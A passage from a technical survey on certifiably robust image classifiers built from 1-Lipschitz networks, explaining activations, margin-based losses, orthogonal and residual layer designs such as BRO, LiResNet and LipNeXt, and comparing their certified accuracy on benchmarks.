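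So the network should have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, which requires every layer to preserve the length of the gradient passing back through it. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, call this gradient norm preservation. They proved that if a network with weight matrices of norm at most 1 has such a gradient, every weight matrix can be replaced with a matrix whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the function the network computes. Restricting the search to orthogonal layers therefore loses none of these functions. Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value does not generally make it orthogonal, because the other singular values can remain well below 1.

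### How ReLU wastes the budget

Activation functions sit between the linear layers and make the network nonlinear. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it does not increase the network's Lipschitz bound, but it discards any change to an input that stays negative.

The absolute value |x| has slope 1 on both sides of zero, but a network of two linear layers with norm at most 1 and a ReLU between them can reach only half that slope. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x. ReLU then sets one of the two numbers to zero and leaves |x|/√2 in the other place. Because the last layer's norm is at most 1, it can add the two numbers with weights of 1/√2 each, which gives |x|/2.

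Anil and colleagues proved that no choice of weights avoids this problem completely. ReLU preserves the gradient only where its input is positive. For a network to have slope 1 almost everywhere, all the units that affect its output must have positive inputs almost everywhere. ReLU leaves these inputs unchanged, so the network is linear. The same theorem covers sigmoid, tanh and every other 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on one number at a time and never decreases.

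Their alternative is to sort the outputs of a layer. MaxMin, which some papers call MinMax, sorts them in pairs, with the larger number first. It only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the activation vector in the forward pass and of the gradient in the backward pass. It is still nonlinear because the order depends on the input. In the example above, MaxMin turns (x/√2, −x/√2) into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then returns exactly |x|. GroupSort generalizes MaxMin to groups of any size.

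The difference grows with the number of dimensions. Anil and colleagues trained networks to reproduce cone-shaped functions of slope 1, where a perfect score is 1. With 512 input dimensions and seven layers, ReLU networks scored 0.49 and MaxMin networks scored 0.88. Networks that sorted the whole layer scored 1.00, though Anil and colleagues report that full sorting is often harder to train than MaxMin.

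These functions were chosen because they need the full slope everywhere, which real classification may not require. To check, Anil and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with a permitted Lipschitz constant of 10, and found a milder form of the trade-off that the theorem predicts. The GroupSort network came close to the limit at the training images, while the ReLU network reached only about 8. ReLU networks under tight limits also kept many more of their units active. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were active on every image and so added no nonlinearity.

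The theorem applies to plain stacks of layers. According to Brau and colleagues, *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) shows that ReLU has no such limitation in suitably designed residual networks.

### Training for margin

Once L is fixed at 1, the certified radius depends only on the margin. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins certifies radii that are correct but close to zero. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability after applying softmax to the scores. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot reduce this loss by making all its scores larger, as an ordinary network can, and the loss does not specify a target radius.

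**Hinge loss.** The most direct correction puts the target radius ε into the loss. Let M be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The hinge loss is

max(0, √2·L·ε − M).

For ε = 72/255 and L = 1, the required margin is 0.40. An image with a margin of 0.25 has a loss of 0.15. The loss is zero for margins of 0.40 or more, so it does not train the network for larger radii. Anil and colleagues used a version that applies the same penalty to every rival class.

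Tsuzuku and colleagues trained with cross-entropy but first added √2·L·ε to the score of every wrong class, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and ε is the target radius. The correct class therefore had to beat every other class by that margin. The margin grows with L, so a steeper network needs a larger one. If ε is extremely large, a constant function that gives the same output for every image minimizes the loss.

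Brau and colleagues report that Prach and Lampert later added a temperature t. In this form the loss is

t · cross-entropy(softmax((F(x) − m·e_y)/t), y),

where y is the correct class, e_y is a vector with a 1 in the place of that class and zeros elsewhere, and m is the handicap, typically √2·L·ε. As t approaches zero, this loss turns into the hinge loss. A higher temperature keeps rewarding margins beyond the target. Consider two classes, a target margin of 0.40 and an image that already has a margin of 0.60. At t = 0.05 the loss pushes for more margin with only 2% of its full force, but at t = 1 it still pushes with 45%. This fits the observation of Brau and colleagues that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii and cost clean accuracy.

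**The abstention class.** Leino and colleagues moved the certificate into the network's output. Their GloRo Net (short for "globally robust") adds one more class, written ⊥, which means "cannot certify". If i is the class with the highest score, the score of ⊥ is

F_⊥(x) = the largest value of F_j(x) + ε·K_ij over all other classes j,

where K_ij is a Lipschitz bound for the difference between the scores of i and j. This is the highest level that any rival could reach, relative to i, after a perturbation of length ε. If it exceeds the score of i, the network answers ⊥. Whenever it gives an ordinary class instead, the prediction has a certified radius of at least ε.

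Suppose the correct class scores 1.0, two rivals score 0.9 and 0.2, and ε·K_ij is 0.40 for both rivals. The score of ⊥ is then 0.9 + 0.40 = 1.3, which exceeds 1.0, so the network abstains even though the correct class outscores both rivals.

Training treats ⊥ as a class that is never the correct answer and applies ordinary cross-entropy. An image then counts as a success only if the network classifies it correctly and certifies it. Since the score of ⊥ includes K_ij, training can also lower the loss by making the network less steep, and no layer needs a fixed constant of 1. Leino and colleagues got even better results from a loss with separate terms for correct predictions and certified ones, with an adjustable balance between them.

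**EMMA.** The score of ⊥ depends on a single rival class. In the example, the class at 0.9 sets the score and the class at 0.2 has no effect. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that this slows training when there are many classes, because pushing one rival down lets another take its place. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, more than 30% of images had a different strongest rival from one epoch (pass through the training data) to the next during the first 100 epochs. The share was about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

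Their loss, Efficient Margin Maximization or EMMA, raises the scores of all the rivals at once:

−log [ exp(F_y) / Σ_j exp(F_j + ε_j·K_yj) ].

Here ε_j is the radius that the network can currently certify against class j, limited to the range from 0 to the target ε. If the correct class leads class j by too little to certify the target radius, the score of class j rises just enough to equal that of the correct class. In the example, the score of 0.9 rises to 1.0 and the score of 0.2 rises to 0.6, whereas the fixed increase used by Tsuzuku and colleagues would raise the first to 1.3. If class j already scores higher than the correct class, its score doesn't change. The radius used in training therefore grows as the network improves, until it reaches the target.

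**Logit annealing.** Another approach rewards margin without any upper limit. Certificate regularisation subtracts a multiple of the margin from the cross-entropy whenever the prediction is correct. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, found that the reward switches on abruptly when a prediction becomes correct. It then pulls hardest on the images about which the network is already most confident, at the expense of the rest of the batch. Their own loss does the opposite:

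−T·(1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after an offset and a temperature T, as above. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks as p rises, so images with comfortable margins gradually drop out of the training. With their settings (an offset of 2, T = 0.75 and β = 5) and only two classes, the factor is 0.57 at a margin of 0.4, 0.31 at a margin of 1.0 and 0.03 at a margin of 2.0.

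They justify this by arguing that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity for large margins everywhere, so enlarging a margin that is already sufficient wastes capacity that other images need. Their theorem only partly supports this argument. They prove that when capacity is small, the margin loss on the training images cannot fall far below the error rate on new images, but this rules out very little for a classifier that rarely errs.

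The measurements are more persuasive. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. Logit annealing also produced less spread-out radii than certificate regularisation. In an ImageNet test that changed only the loss, certified accuracy at 108/255 rose from 16.9% to 18.7%. But on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of the smaller of two networks fell from 42.7% to 40.7% at the same radius, although it rose slightly at 36/255. One would expect this pattern from a loss that puts less weight on images with large margins.

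### The defenders' argument

Defenders of 1-Lipschitz networks first argue that the certificate applies to the same function that produces the label. Brau and colleagues call such a network certifiable by design. Randomized smoothing instead certifies an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, which the user can only estimate.

No sampling means no failure probability, and Hu and colleagues name malware detection and autonomous driving as uses where a deterministic guarantee may be preferable. A Lipschitz network's bound depends only on its weights, so one computation after training serves every later image and every radius. What remains for each image is a subtraction and a division. (All this assumes that the software computes the bound correctly, and some certifiers have failed to.)

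Perhaps the strongest argument for 1-Lipschitz networks is that they can be trained directly on the quantity later used to certify them, because the ratio of margin to Lipschitz bound is a differentiable function of the weights. Leino and colleagues contrast this with adversarial training, which underestimates the share of images an attacker could flip because its attacks may miss the worst perturbations. Training with an abstention class overestimates that share, so a low training error proves that an attacker could flip few of the training images. Randomized smoothing also has training methods that target the certified radius, such as MACER, but they have to estimate it from noisy samples at every step.

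The drawback is that the whole network has to be built or trained to be 1-Lipschitz. Unlike denoised smoothing, this approach cannot use a strong pretrained classifier as is.

Optimising the certificate does not make it tight. Lai and colleagues attacked one of their CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and compared its accuracy under attack with its certified accuracy.

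| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

Some images in the gap may be vulnerable to attacks AutoAttack did not find. But the gap more than triples from the smallest radius to the largest, which suggests that dividing the margin by a global Lipschitz bound fails to certify much of the network's real robustness at larger radii.

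## Orthogonal, almost-orthogonal and residual layers

A 1-Lipschitz network needs linear layers that never lengthen a vector and, ideally, never shorten one. An ordinary training step breaks this property because it adjusts every weight to reduce the loss. Some designers compute each layer's matrix from unconstrained parameters, using a formula that always gives a suitable matrix. Others change the training step, or leave the weights free and measure the resulting Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues also describe an older method that adds a penalty to the loss for departures from orthogonality. The penalty brings the matrices close to orthogonal but does not guarantee a bound on their Lipschitz constants.

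### From free weights to an orthogonal matrix

Most orthogonal layers use a formula to compute an orthogonal matrix W from an unconstrained matrix θ, then multiply the input by W. Training adjusts θ by passing gradients through the formula, so the usual optimisers work unchanged.

| Method | Orthogonal matrix W | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ | matrix inverse |
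| Matrix exponential (SOC) | I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, with A = θ − θᵀ | truncated series |
| Polar factor (LOT) | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | Newton iterations |
| Cholesky | θ(Lᵀ)⁻¹, with θᵀθ = LLᵀ and L lower triangular | triangular system |
| Block reflector (BRO) | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, with θ taller than it is wide | small matrix inverse |

The Cayley transform works on a skew-symmetric matrix, one whose transpose is its negative, and subtracting θᵀ from θ always produces one. Suppose θ has the rows (3, 0.7) and (0.2, −1). With semicolons between rows,

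A = [0, 0.5; −0.5, 0]

I − A = [1, −0.5; 0.5, 1]

(I + A)⁻¹ = [1, −0.5; 0.5, 1] / 1.25

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6].

The columns of W have length 1 and are perpendicular, so W is orthogonal. It rotates every vector by about 53°. The four numbers in θ affect the result only through the difference 0.7 − 0.2. The construction gives an orthogonal matrix at any size because I + A is the transpose of I − A and the two commute, so WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I. In two dimensions it can produce every rotation except 180°, but no reflections.

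The matrix exponential of the same A is also a rotation, by 0.5 radians (about 29°). Its drawback is that a program has to truncate the infinite series that defines it.

The polar factor and the Cholesky method both orthogonalize θ directly. The polar factor replaces every singular value of θ with 1 and keeps the singular directions, which gives the orthogonal matrix closest to θ. The Cholesky method gives the same result as the Gram–Schmidt process, which orthogonalizes the columns one at a time. If θ has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), Gram–Schmidt keeps the first and turns the second by 45° to (0, 1), whereas the polar factor turns the first by about 27° and the second by about 18°. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Cholesky version and reports that it is typically twice as fast as the Cayley transform.

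The block reflector is the newest of the five. The matrix θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ projects a vector onto the space that the columns of θ span, and subtracting this projection twice reverses that part of the vector and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a single column (1, 1) gives W = [0, −1; −1, 0]. If θ were square, W would be −I whatever the weights, so θ must have fewer columns than rows, which also makes the inverse smaller and faster to compute. Lai and colleagues, who designed the layer, concede that it can't represent every orthogonal matrix. It can't produce the 53° rotation above, for instance, although two reflections in a row would.

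Approximation errors matter because the certificate assumes a constant of exactly 1. According to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024), SOC scales A to norm 1 and keeps five terms of the series in training and twelve when the network is used. The omitted terms amount to at most about 1% with five terms and almost nothing with twelve. However, Lai and colleagues cite earlier work in which SOC layers exceeded the bound. They also found that LOT's Newton iterations can fail to produce an orthogonal matrix, even in 64-bit arithmetic, if training starts from a standard random initialisation instead of the identity. The Cayley and BRO formulas use no truncated series or iteration.

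### Why convolutions are harder

Image networks rely on convolutions, which apply the same small kernel of weights at every position in the image. A convolution is a linear map, so in principle one could write it as a matrix and orthogonalise that, but the matrix would be very large. A feature map (the image as it looks inside the network) of 32 × 32 positions with 64 channels has 65,536 numbers, so the matrix would have about 4.3 billion entries, compared with 36,864 weights in the 3 × 3 kernel.

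Normalising a convolution's kernel to length 1 does not make the layer orthogonal, because the kernel overlaps itself at neighbouring positions. For example, the single-channel kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) has length 1, but it multiplies a constant signal by about 1.41 and maps a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 to zero.

Hu and colleagues state in *LipNeXt* that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves length only when its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign, so a useful orthogonal convolution has to mix channels as well as positions. To preserve length, shifted copies of the kernel must be perpendicular to each other. If a kernel with several nonzero weights is shifted until only its two end weights overlap, the dot product is the product of those two weights, which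 isn't zero. This argument holds if the kernel spans no more than half the image, a condition missing from the paper's theorem. On a loop of four pixels, for example, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves length.

Block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP) builds a k × k kernel from 2k − 1 small matrices. It chains together steps that each split the channels into two perpendicular groups and shift one group by a pixel. Neither the split nor the shift changes any length, so a chain of horizontal and vertical steps is an orthogonal convolution. BCOP orthogonalises the small matrices by repeatedly replacing every singular value s with (3s − s³)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Brau and colleagues point out that this is the same as taking gradient steps of a particular size on the old orthogonality penalty, so the penalty method amounts to stopping the iteration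 early.

Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) applies the exponential series to the convolution itself. The layer repeatedly convolves its input with a skew-symmetric kernel and adds up the results with weights 1, 1/2, 1/6 and so on. Each layer therefore performs several convolutions, and one can't store the sum as a small kernel after training.

Cayley, LOT and BRO convolutions use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. A convolution with wrap-around acts on each wave separately. For an s × s feature map with c channels, this replaces one huge matrix with s² complex c × c matrices, one for each frequency. The Fourier transform preserves length when suitably scaled, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when all the small matrices are orthogonal in the complex sense. In the one-channel example, these matrices are single numbers, with absolute value 1.41 at the lowest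 frequency and 0 at the highest. Each layer applies its formula from the table to every small matrix.

The disadvantage is that the resulting kernel covers the whole image, so even after training the network has to transform every feature map to the frequency domain and back. The wrap-around also mixes opposite edges of the image. Lai and colleagues reduce this mixing by padding the image with zeros and cropping the output, which slightly lowers the output's L2 norm.

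### Almost-orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer, AOL, gives up exact orthogonality in exchange for a simple formula. It takes a free matrix P and multiplies column i by

d_i = ( Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij )^(−1/2).

The entry (i, j) of PᵀP is the dot product of columns i and j, so the formula shrinks a column that is long or that overlaps heavily with others. If D is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the largest singular value of PD is at most 1. To see this, expand the squared length of the output:

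‖PDx‖² = Σ_ij (PᵀP)_ij · d_i x_i · d_j x_j

≤ Σ_ij |PᵀP|_ij · (d_i² x_i² + d_j² x_j²)/2

= Σ_i d_i² x_i² · Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij

= Σ_i x_i² = ‖x‖².

The inequality uses ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2. The next line uses the symmetry of PᵀP, and the last line holds because d_i² is one divided by the sum over j.

For a matrix with 2 and 0.5 on the diagonal, the formula gives the factors 0.5 and 2, and PD is the identity. Dividing the same matrix by its largest singular value would leave 1 and 0.25. Whenever the columns are perpendicular, AOL produces an exactly orthogonal matrix. If they overlap it doesn't: the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) lead to singular values of 1 and 0.41. (Both *LipNeXt* and *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* print the exponent as −1 instead of −1/2. That can't be right, because it would turn the 1 × 1 matrix 0.5 into 2.)

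The rescaling extends to convolutions without a Fourier transform because one can compute the sums directly from the kernel. Hu and colleagues report experiments in which AOL layers and the similar CPL and SLL layers are nearly orthogonal by the end of training. This is plausible because a layer that shortens vectors also shrinks the margins that the loss rewards.

### Residual layers with a constant of 1

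A residual layer computes r(x) = x + g(x), adding its own input to the output of a branch g. This design made very deep ordinary networks trainable, so it was natural to try it in Lipschitz networks. But if g has Lipschitz constant K, the triangle inequality gives only

‖r(x) − r(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + K)·‖x − x′‖.

The bound is exact only if the branch moves its output in the same direction as the input moved. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, which would make the constant closer to √(1 + K²). With K = 1 and twelve layers, the bound is 2¹² = 4,096, while perpendicular changes would give 64. Dividing each layer's output by 1 + K makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, but the twelve layers together would then shrink perpendicular changes by a factor of 64.

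The convex potential layer, CPL, gets a constant of 1 by using the same matrix twice, with a minus sign:

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W and σ is an activation, such as ReLU, that never decreases and has slope at most 1. Suppose two inputs differ by d. The outputs of σ then differ by SWd, where S is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, and the outputs of the layer differ by

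(I − (2/‖W‖²) · WᵀSW) · d.

WᵀSW is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖², so the matrix in brackets has eigenvalues between −1 and 1 and can't lengthen d. The branch always counteracts the change in the input, and the factor 2 keeps it from overcorrecting so much that the change grows.

With a single number as input and W = 1, the layer computes x − 2·max(0, x) = −|x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere. Two linear layers of norm 1 with a ReLU between them can produce at most |x|/2, so the residual connection removes this limitation of ReLU in this case.

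CPL divides every row of W by the same number, so one strong row weakens all the others. If W has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal, the layer turns the first coordinate into −|x| but reduces positive values of the second by only 12.5%. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer, SLL, fixes this with the AOL factors:

x − 2WD²σ(Wᵀx + b),

where D is the diagonal matrix computed from W by the AOL formula. WD has norm at most 1, so the eigenvalues of WD²Wᵀ lie between 0 and 1, and the argument for CPL applies again. In the example, both coordinates now become −|x|. The full version has an extra set of learnable positive numbers that adjusts the balance between the columns of W. SLL also avoids having to estimate ‖W‖.

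Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer has no residual connection, but it too builds the activation into the layer. In its simplest form it computes

√2 · Aᵀσ(√2 · Bx + b),

where A and B, set side by side, form a matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Hu, Leino and colleagues note that a Cayley transform supplies this matrix. Bounding the two linear maps separately could give a constant as large as 2, since each has norm up to √2. Bounding them together gives 1. With S as before, the layer changes a difference d into 2AᵀSBd, and AᵀSB is an off-diagonal block of a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Such a block can't have a norm above ½. The layer can therefore use weights that a separate check of each map would rule out.

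### LiResNet

Hu and colleagues kept the plain residual form in LiResNet, the linear residual network of 2023, but took the activation out of the branch:

r(x) = x + Conv(x).

The sum is a single convolution, whose kernel is the branch's kernel with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. The bound 1 + K is therefore unnecessary. If the branch computes −0.5x, for instance, that bound is 1.5, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0.5. A MinMax activation after each block makes the network nonlinear.

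LiResNet measures each layer's Lipschitz constant by power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly applies the layer, applies its transpose and rescales the result to length 1. The vector turns towards the direction that the layer stretches most, and the factor by which the layer stretches the vector approaches the largest singular value. For a layer with singular values 2 and 1 and a starting vector halfway between the two corresponding directions, the successive estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00. The loss includes the product of the measured constants, so training keeps that product down, but no layer's constant is forced to be 1. Brau and colleagues warn that power iteration approaches the true value from below. Stopping too early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large, so the final certificate needs a fully converged value or a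 method that bounds the constant from above.

A LiResNet has a stem that turns the image into a 16 × 16 grid of features, a backbone of identical residual blocks, a neck that flattens the grid into a vector, and a final linear layer that computes the class scores. On ImageNet, the stem splits the image into 14 × 14 pixel patches.

To test whether the linear branch was responsible for the network's results, Hu and colleagues trained three backbones of different depths with the same loss and a width of 256 channels. The backbones used plain convolutions, conventional residual blocks with an activation inside the branch, or linear residual blocks. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255.

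| Backbone | CIFAR-10, 6 blocks | 12 blocks | 18 blocks | CIFAR-100, 6 blocks | 12 blocks | 18 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutions | 64.0% | 59.2% | did not converge | 36.5% | 35.0% | did not converge |
| Conventional residual | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 33.5% | 33.5% | 33.6% |
| LiResNet | 65.5% | 66.3% | 66.6% | 37.2% | 37.8% | 38.0% |

A plain convolution can compute anything a linear residual block can, so the collapse of the plain network must come from training. The residual form starts near the identity, which lets gradients through. The conventional residual network trains at every depth but stays four to six points behind LiResNet, as expected from a loose bound.

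The gains from depth are small, though. On CIFAR-10, going from 6 to 36 blocks added 1.4 points, with no gain after the thirtieth block. On Tiny-ImageNet, certified accuracy peaked at 24 blocks. Widening the network from 64 to 512 channels added 2.3 points on CIFAR-10.

### Why attention resists a bound

Large image and language models are now mostly transformers, so the obvious next step would be to certify one. The obstacle is attention. A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens, and attention combines information across them by replacing each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, where the weights depend on dot products between tokens.

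If two tokens are single numbers, ε and t, and the attention weights for the first token are proportional to exp(ε·ε) and exp(ε·t), the output for that token is the weighted average of ε and t. At ε = 0 the weights are equal and the output is t/2. Increasing ε slightly moves the average towards t, and the slope of the output with respect to ε at this point is 1/2 + t²/4, which is 25.5 for t = 10 and about 2,500 for t = 100. Because this slope grows without limit as t increases, no finite Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. Inputs of limited size do have a finite constant, but it grows with the square of that size.

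Layer normalisation, another standard part of a transformer, has a similar defect. It divides by the standard deviation of a token's values, so its slope grows without bound as that standard deviation approaches zero.

Researchers have proposed substitutes for attention that have a finite Lipschitz constant. One scores tokens by their distance instead of their dot product, though its bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Hu and colleagues tested several Lipschitz transformers on CIFAR-10. The version with Lipschitz attention reached 56.6% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Replacing attention with a fixed, learned mixing of positions raised this to 62.6%, and also making the other residual branches linear raised it to 63.3%, compared with more than 66% for LiResNet. The best of these transformers therefore lacked a transformer's defining feature, weights that depend on the input.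 As of 2026, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, consists mainly of square orthogonal matrices that act on the channels, with a simple operation that moves information between positions. It uses neither attention nor convolutions.

No formula produces these matrices from free weights. They start out orthogonal and every training step keeps them so. In two dimensions, one can picture the rotations as points on a circle. An ordinary gradient step moves along a straight line and leaves the circle, whereas LipNeXt moves along the arc. It removes the part of the gradient that would change lengths, which leaves a skew-symmetric matrix A, and then updates the weights by

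X ← X · exp(A).

Both factors are orthogonal, so their product is too. SOC computes the exponential of a whole weight matrix, while LipNeXt needs only the exponential of one small update. With learning rates around 0.001, A is usually tiny. If its norm is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2, and the omitted terms add up to about 0.00002 at most. For larger updates, it adds one or two more terms, and it computes the full exponential only when the norm is 1 or more.

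These errors add up over many steps, so at the end of each epoch the program replaces every matrix with its polar factor. LOT needs this computationally intensive operation at every training step.

LipNeXt also adapts a common training technique that averages the current weights with those from several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, averaging a rotation of 0° with one of 60° shortens every vector by 13%. LipNeXt therefore goes back to the earlier matrix and applies half of the accumulated updates. Leaving out either the polar step or this averaging lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3% or 72.4%.

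To mix positions, LipNeXt uses the one operation that the theorem on single-channel convolutions allows, the shift. Each block applies an orthogonal matrix R to the channels, moves one sixteenth of them one step in each of the four directions, and applies Rᵀ to undo the first rotation. A second orthogonal matrix M, a bias and the activation follow:

output = σ(M Rᵀ Shift(R(x + p)) + b).

Here p is a learned value for each position, and adding it doesn't affect the Lipschitz constant. It compensates for the wrap-around of the shifts, without which the network would have no information about where the edges are. Most of the spatial processing comes from the shifts, and removing them lowers certified accuracy from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also lowers it, to 67.4%, possibly because the network then loses information about the original positions.

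The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged, so it preserves length. At β = 0.5 it is MinMax up to a rotation, since

max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|)/2,

and the minimum is the same expression with a minus sign before |a − b|. The best setting in the tests was β = 0.75, but it beat MinMax by only half a point.

The main practical benefit is speed. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that current chips process quickly. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in this format, so it needed 32 bits, and BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, needs complex arithmetic for its Fourier transforms. On ImageNet, with eight H100 processors, one epoch took 8.9 minutes for a billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for an 86-million-parameter BRONet. Brau and colleagues caution that, at low precision, whether the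 Lipschitz constant is valid depends on rounding throughout training, not just in the final certification.

They also point out that nobody has found a way to make such updates directly on a convolution kernel, a problem LipNeXt avoids by having no kernels.

### How much the choice of layer matters

Researchers who introduce a layer usually test it in their own network with their own training method, so their scores are a poor measure of the layer itself. Prach and colleagues ran the first broad controlled comparison, published in 2024. They put seven layers (AOL, BCOP, Cayley, CPL, LOT, SLL and SOC) into the same convolutional network with the same loss and optimiser. They used four model sizes, from 1.5 to 100 million parameters, and four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet). For each combination, they tried 16 random settings of learning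 rate and weight decay and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

Each network then trained for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU. Because the training time was fixed rather than the number of epochs, a network with slower layers processed fewer images, so the accuracy scores reflect the layers' speed as well as their quality.

After training, AOL and BCOP take as much computation as ordinary convolutions, CPL and SLL need two convolutions per layer, and SOC needs about a dozen. Cayley and LOT need Fourier transforms, and the amount of computation they take doesn't depend on the kernel size.

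Cayley and LOT need much more computation in training as images and networks grow, because they orthogonalise a matrix for every frequency. The layers differ even more in memory use. For a 3 × 3 convolution on a 32 × 32 feature map with 64 channels, their formulas imply that processing the weights requires storing about 170 million numbers with LOT, 6 million with Cayley and fewer than 200,000 with AOL or SLL.

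Brau and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that the residual term in CPL and SLL improves accuracy. They do not name a best layer, because the choice depends on the user's requirements for memory, computing time and radius.

In the Cholesky paper, Hu, Leino and colleagues compared methods for dense layers, which connect every input to every output. They kept a LiResNet backbone fixed and changed only the dense layers near its end. At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the Cholesky and matrix exponential layers both reached 78.1%, Cayley 77.2%, measured and penalised layers 77.0%, Sandwich 76.1%, SLL 75.6% and AOL 75.4%. Exactly orthogonal layers had a small advantage here. An epoch took 32 seconds with Cholesky, 38 with Cayley and 51 with the exponential. In separate tests, adding eight dense layers to the original LiResNet had raised its score by 3.4 points, more than the 2.7-point gap between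 the best and worst of these methods.

Lai and colleagues did the same for convolutions in 2025, training LiResNet with seven kinds of convolutional layer, all with logit annealing loss and synthetic data. "Measured" refers to LiResNet's own layers.

| Layer | Layers in backbone | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Certified at 36/255, CIFAR-10 | Certified at 108/255, CIFAR-10 | Certified at 36/255, CIFAR-100 |
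|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 85.7% | 76.4% | 52.2% | 47.6% |
| Cayley | 6 | 86.7% | 77.7% | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| Cholesky | 6 | 85.4% | 76.6% | 53.3% | 47.4% |
| SLL | 12 | 85.6% | 76.8% | 53.3% | 47.6% |
| SOC | 12 | 86.6% | 78.2% | 54.1% | 48.9% |
| Measured | 12 | 86.7% | 78.1% | 54.2% | 48.9% |
| BRO | 12 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% | 49.1% |

At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the best and worst layers differ by less than two points. The comparison isn't quite even because LOT, Cayley and Cholesky used fewer layers to fit into memory. Still, a backbone with two LOT layers came within two points of one with twelve BRO layers. The differences between BRO, SOC and the other measured layers are too small to rank them, and on CIFAR-100 SOC leads BRO by 0.6 points at 108/255.

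The spread is much wider when Lai and colleagues compare their BRONet with earlier networks, with certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 ranging from 61.4% for a Cayley network to 70.6% for BRONet. None of these networks used synthetic data, but each had its own design and training method, so much of the difference must come from the architecture, the loss and the amount of training. But when Hu and colleagues replaced the layers of a LiResNet with SLL layers in a 2023 test, certified accuracy fell from 66.9% to 59.5%. They used a different loss and no synthetic data, so the choice of layer may matter more under less favourable training conditions.

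BRO's clearer advantage is that it uses fewer computing resources. In a smaller standard network, LOT and BRO scored about the same at the narrowest width, but LOT ran out of memory on Tiny-ImageNet at the two larger widths. On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues changed LiResNet one step at a time. After they changed the loss, replacing a learned downsampling layer with length-preserving pooling raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 36.6% to 37.1%, and switching to BRO layers then raised it to 37.6%.

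LipNeXt's lead at a similar size is also modest at small radii. Without synthetic data, its 64-million-parameter version reached 71.2% at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, against 70.6% for a BRONet with 68 million. At 108/255 the gap was wider, 45.9% to 42.5%, but an AOL network from 2022 had the highest score at that radius, 49.0%, with a clean accuracy of only 71.6%. The loss that Prach and Lampert used is a more likely reason for this than the AOL layer. The loss has a temperature setting that can trade clean accuracy for larger margins, while the layer came last at 108/255 in the test of dense layers.

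## Certificates from one pass and certificates from sampling

Certifying an image with a trained 1-Lipschitz network takes one pass through the network, a subtraction and a division. A randomized smoothing certificate depends on the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy of the image to the top class, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues estimate this probability by sampling, and most later work on smoothing follows their procedure.

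### From votes to a certificate

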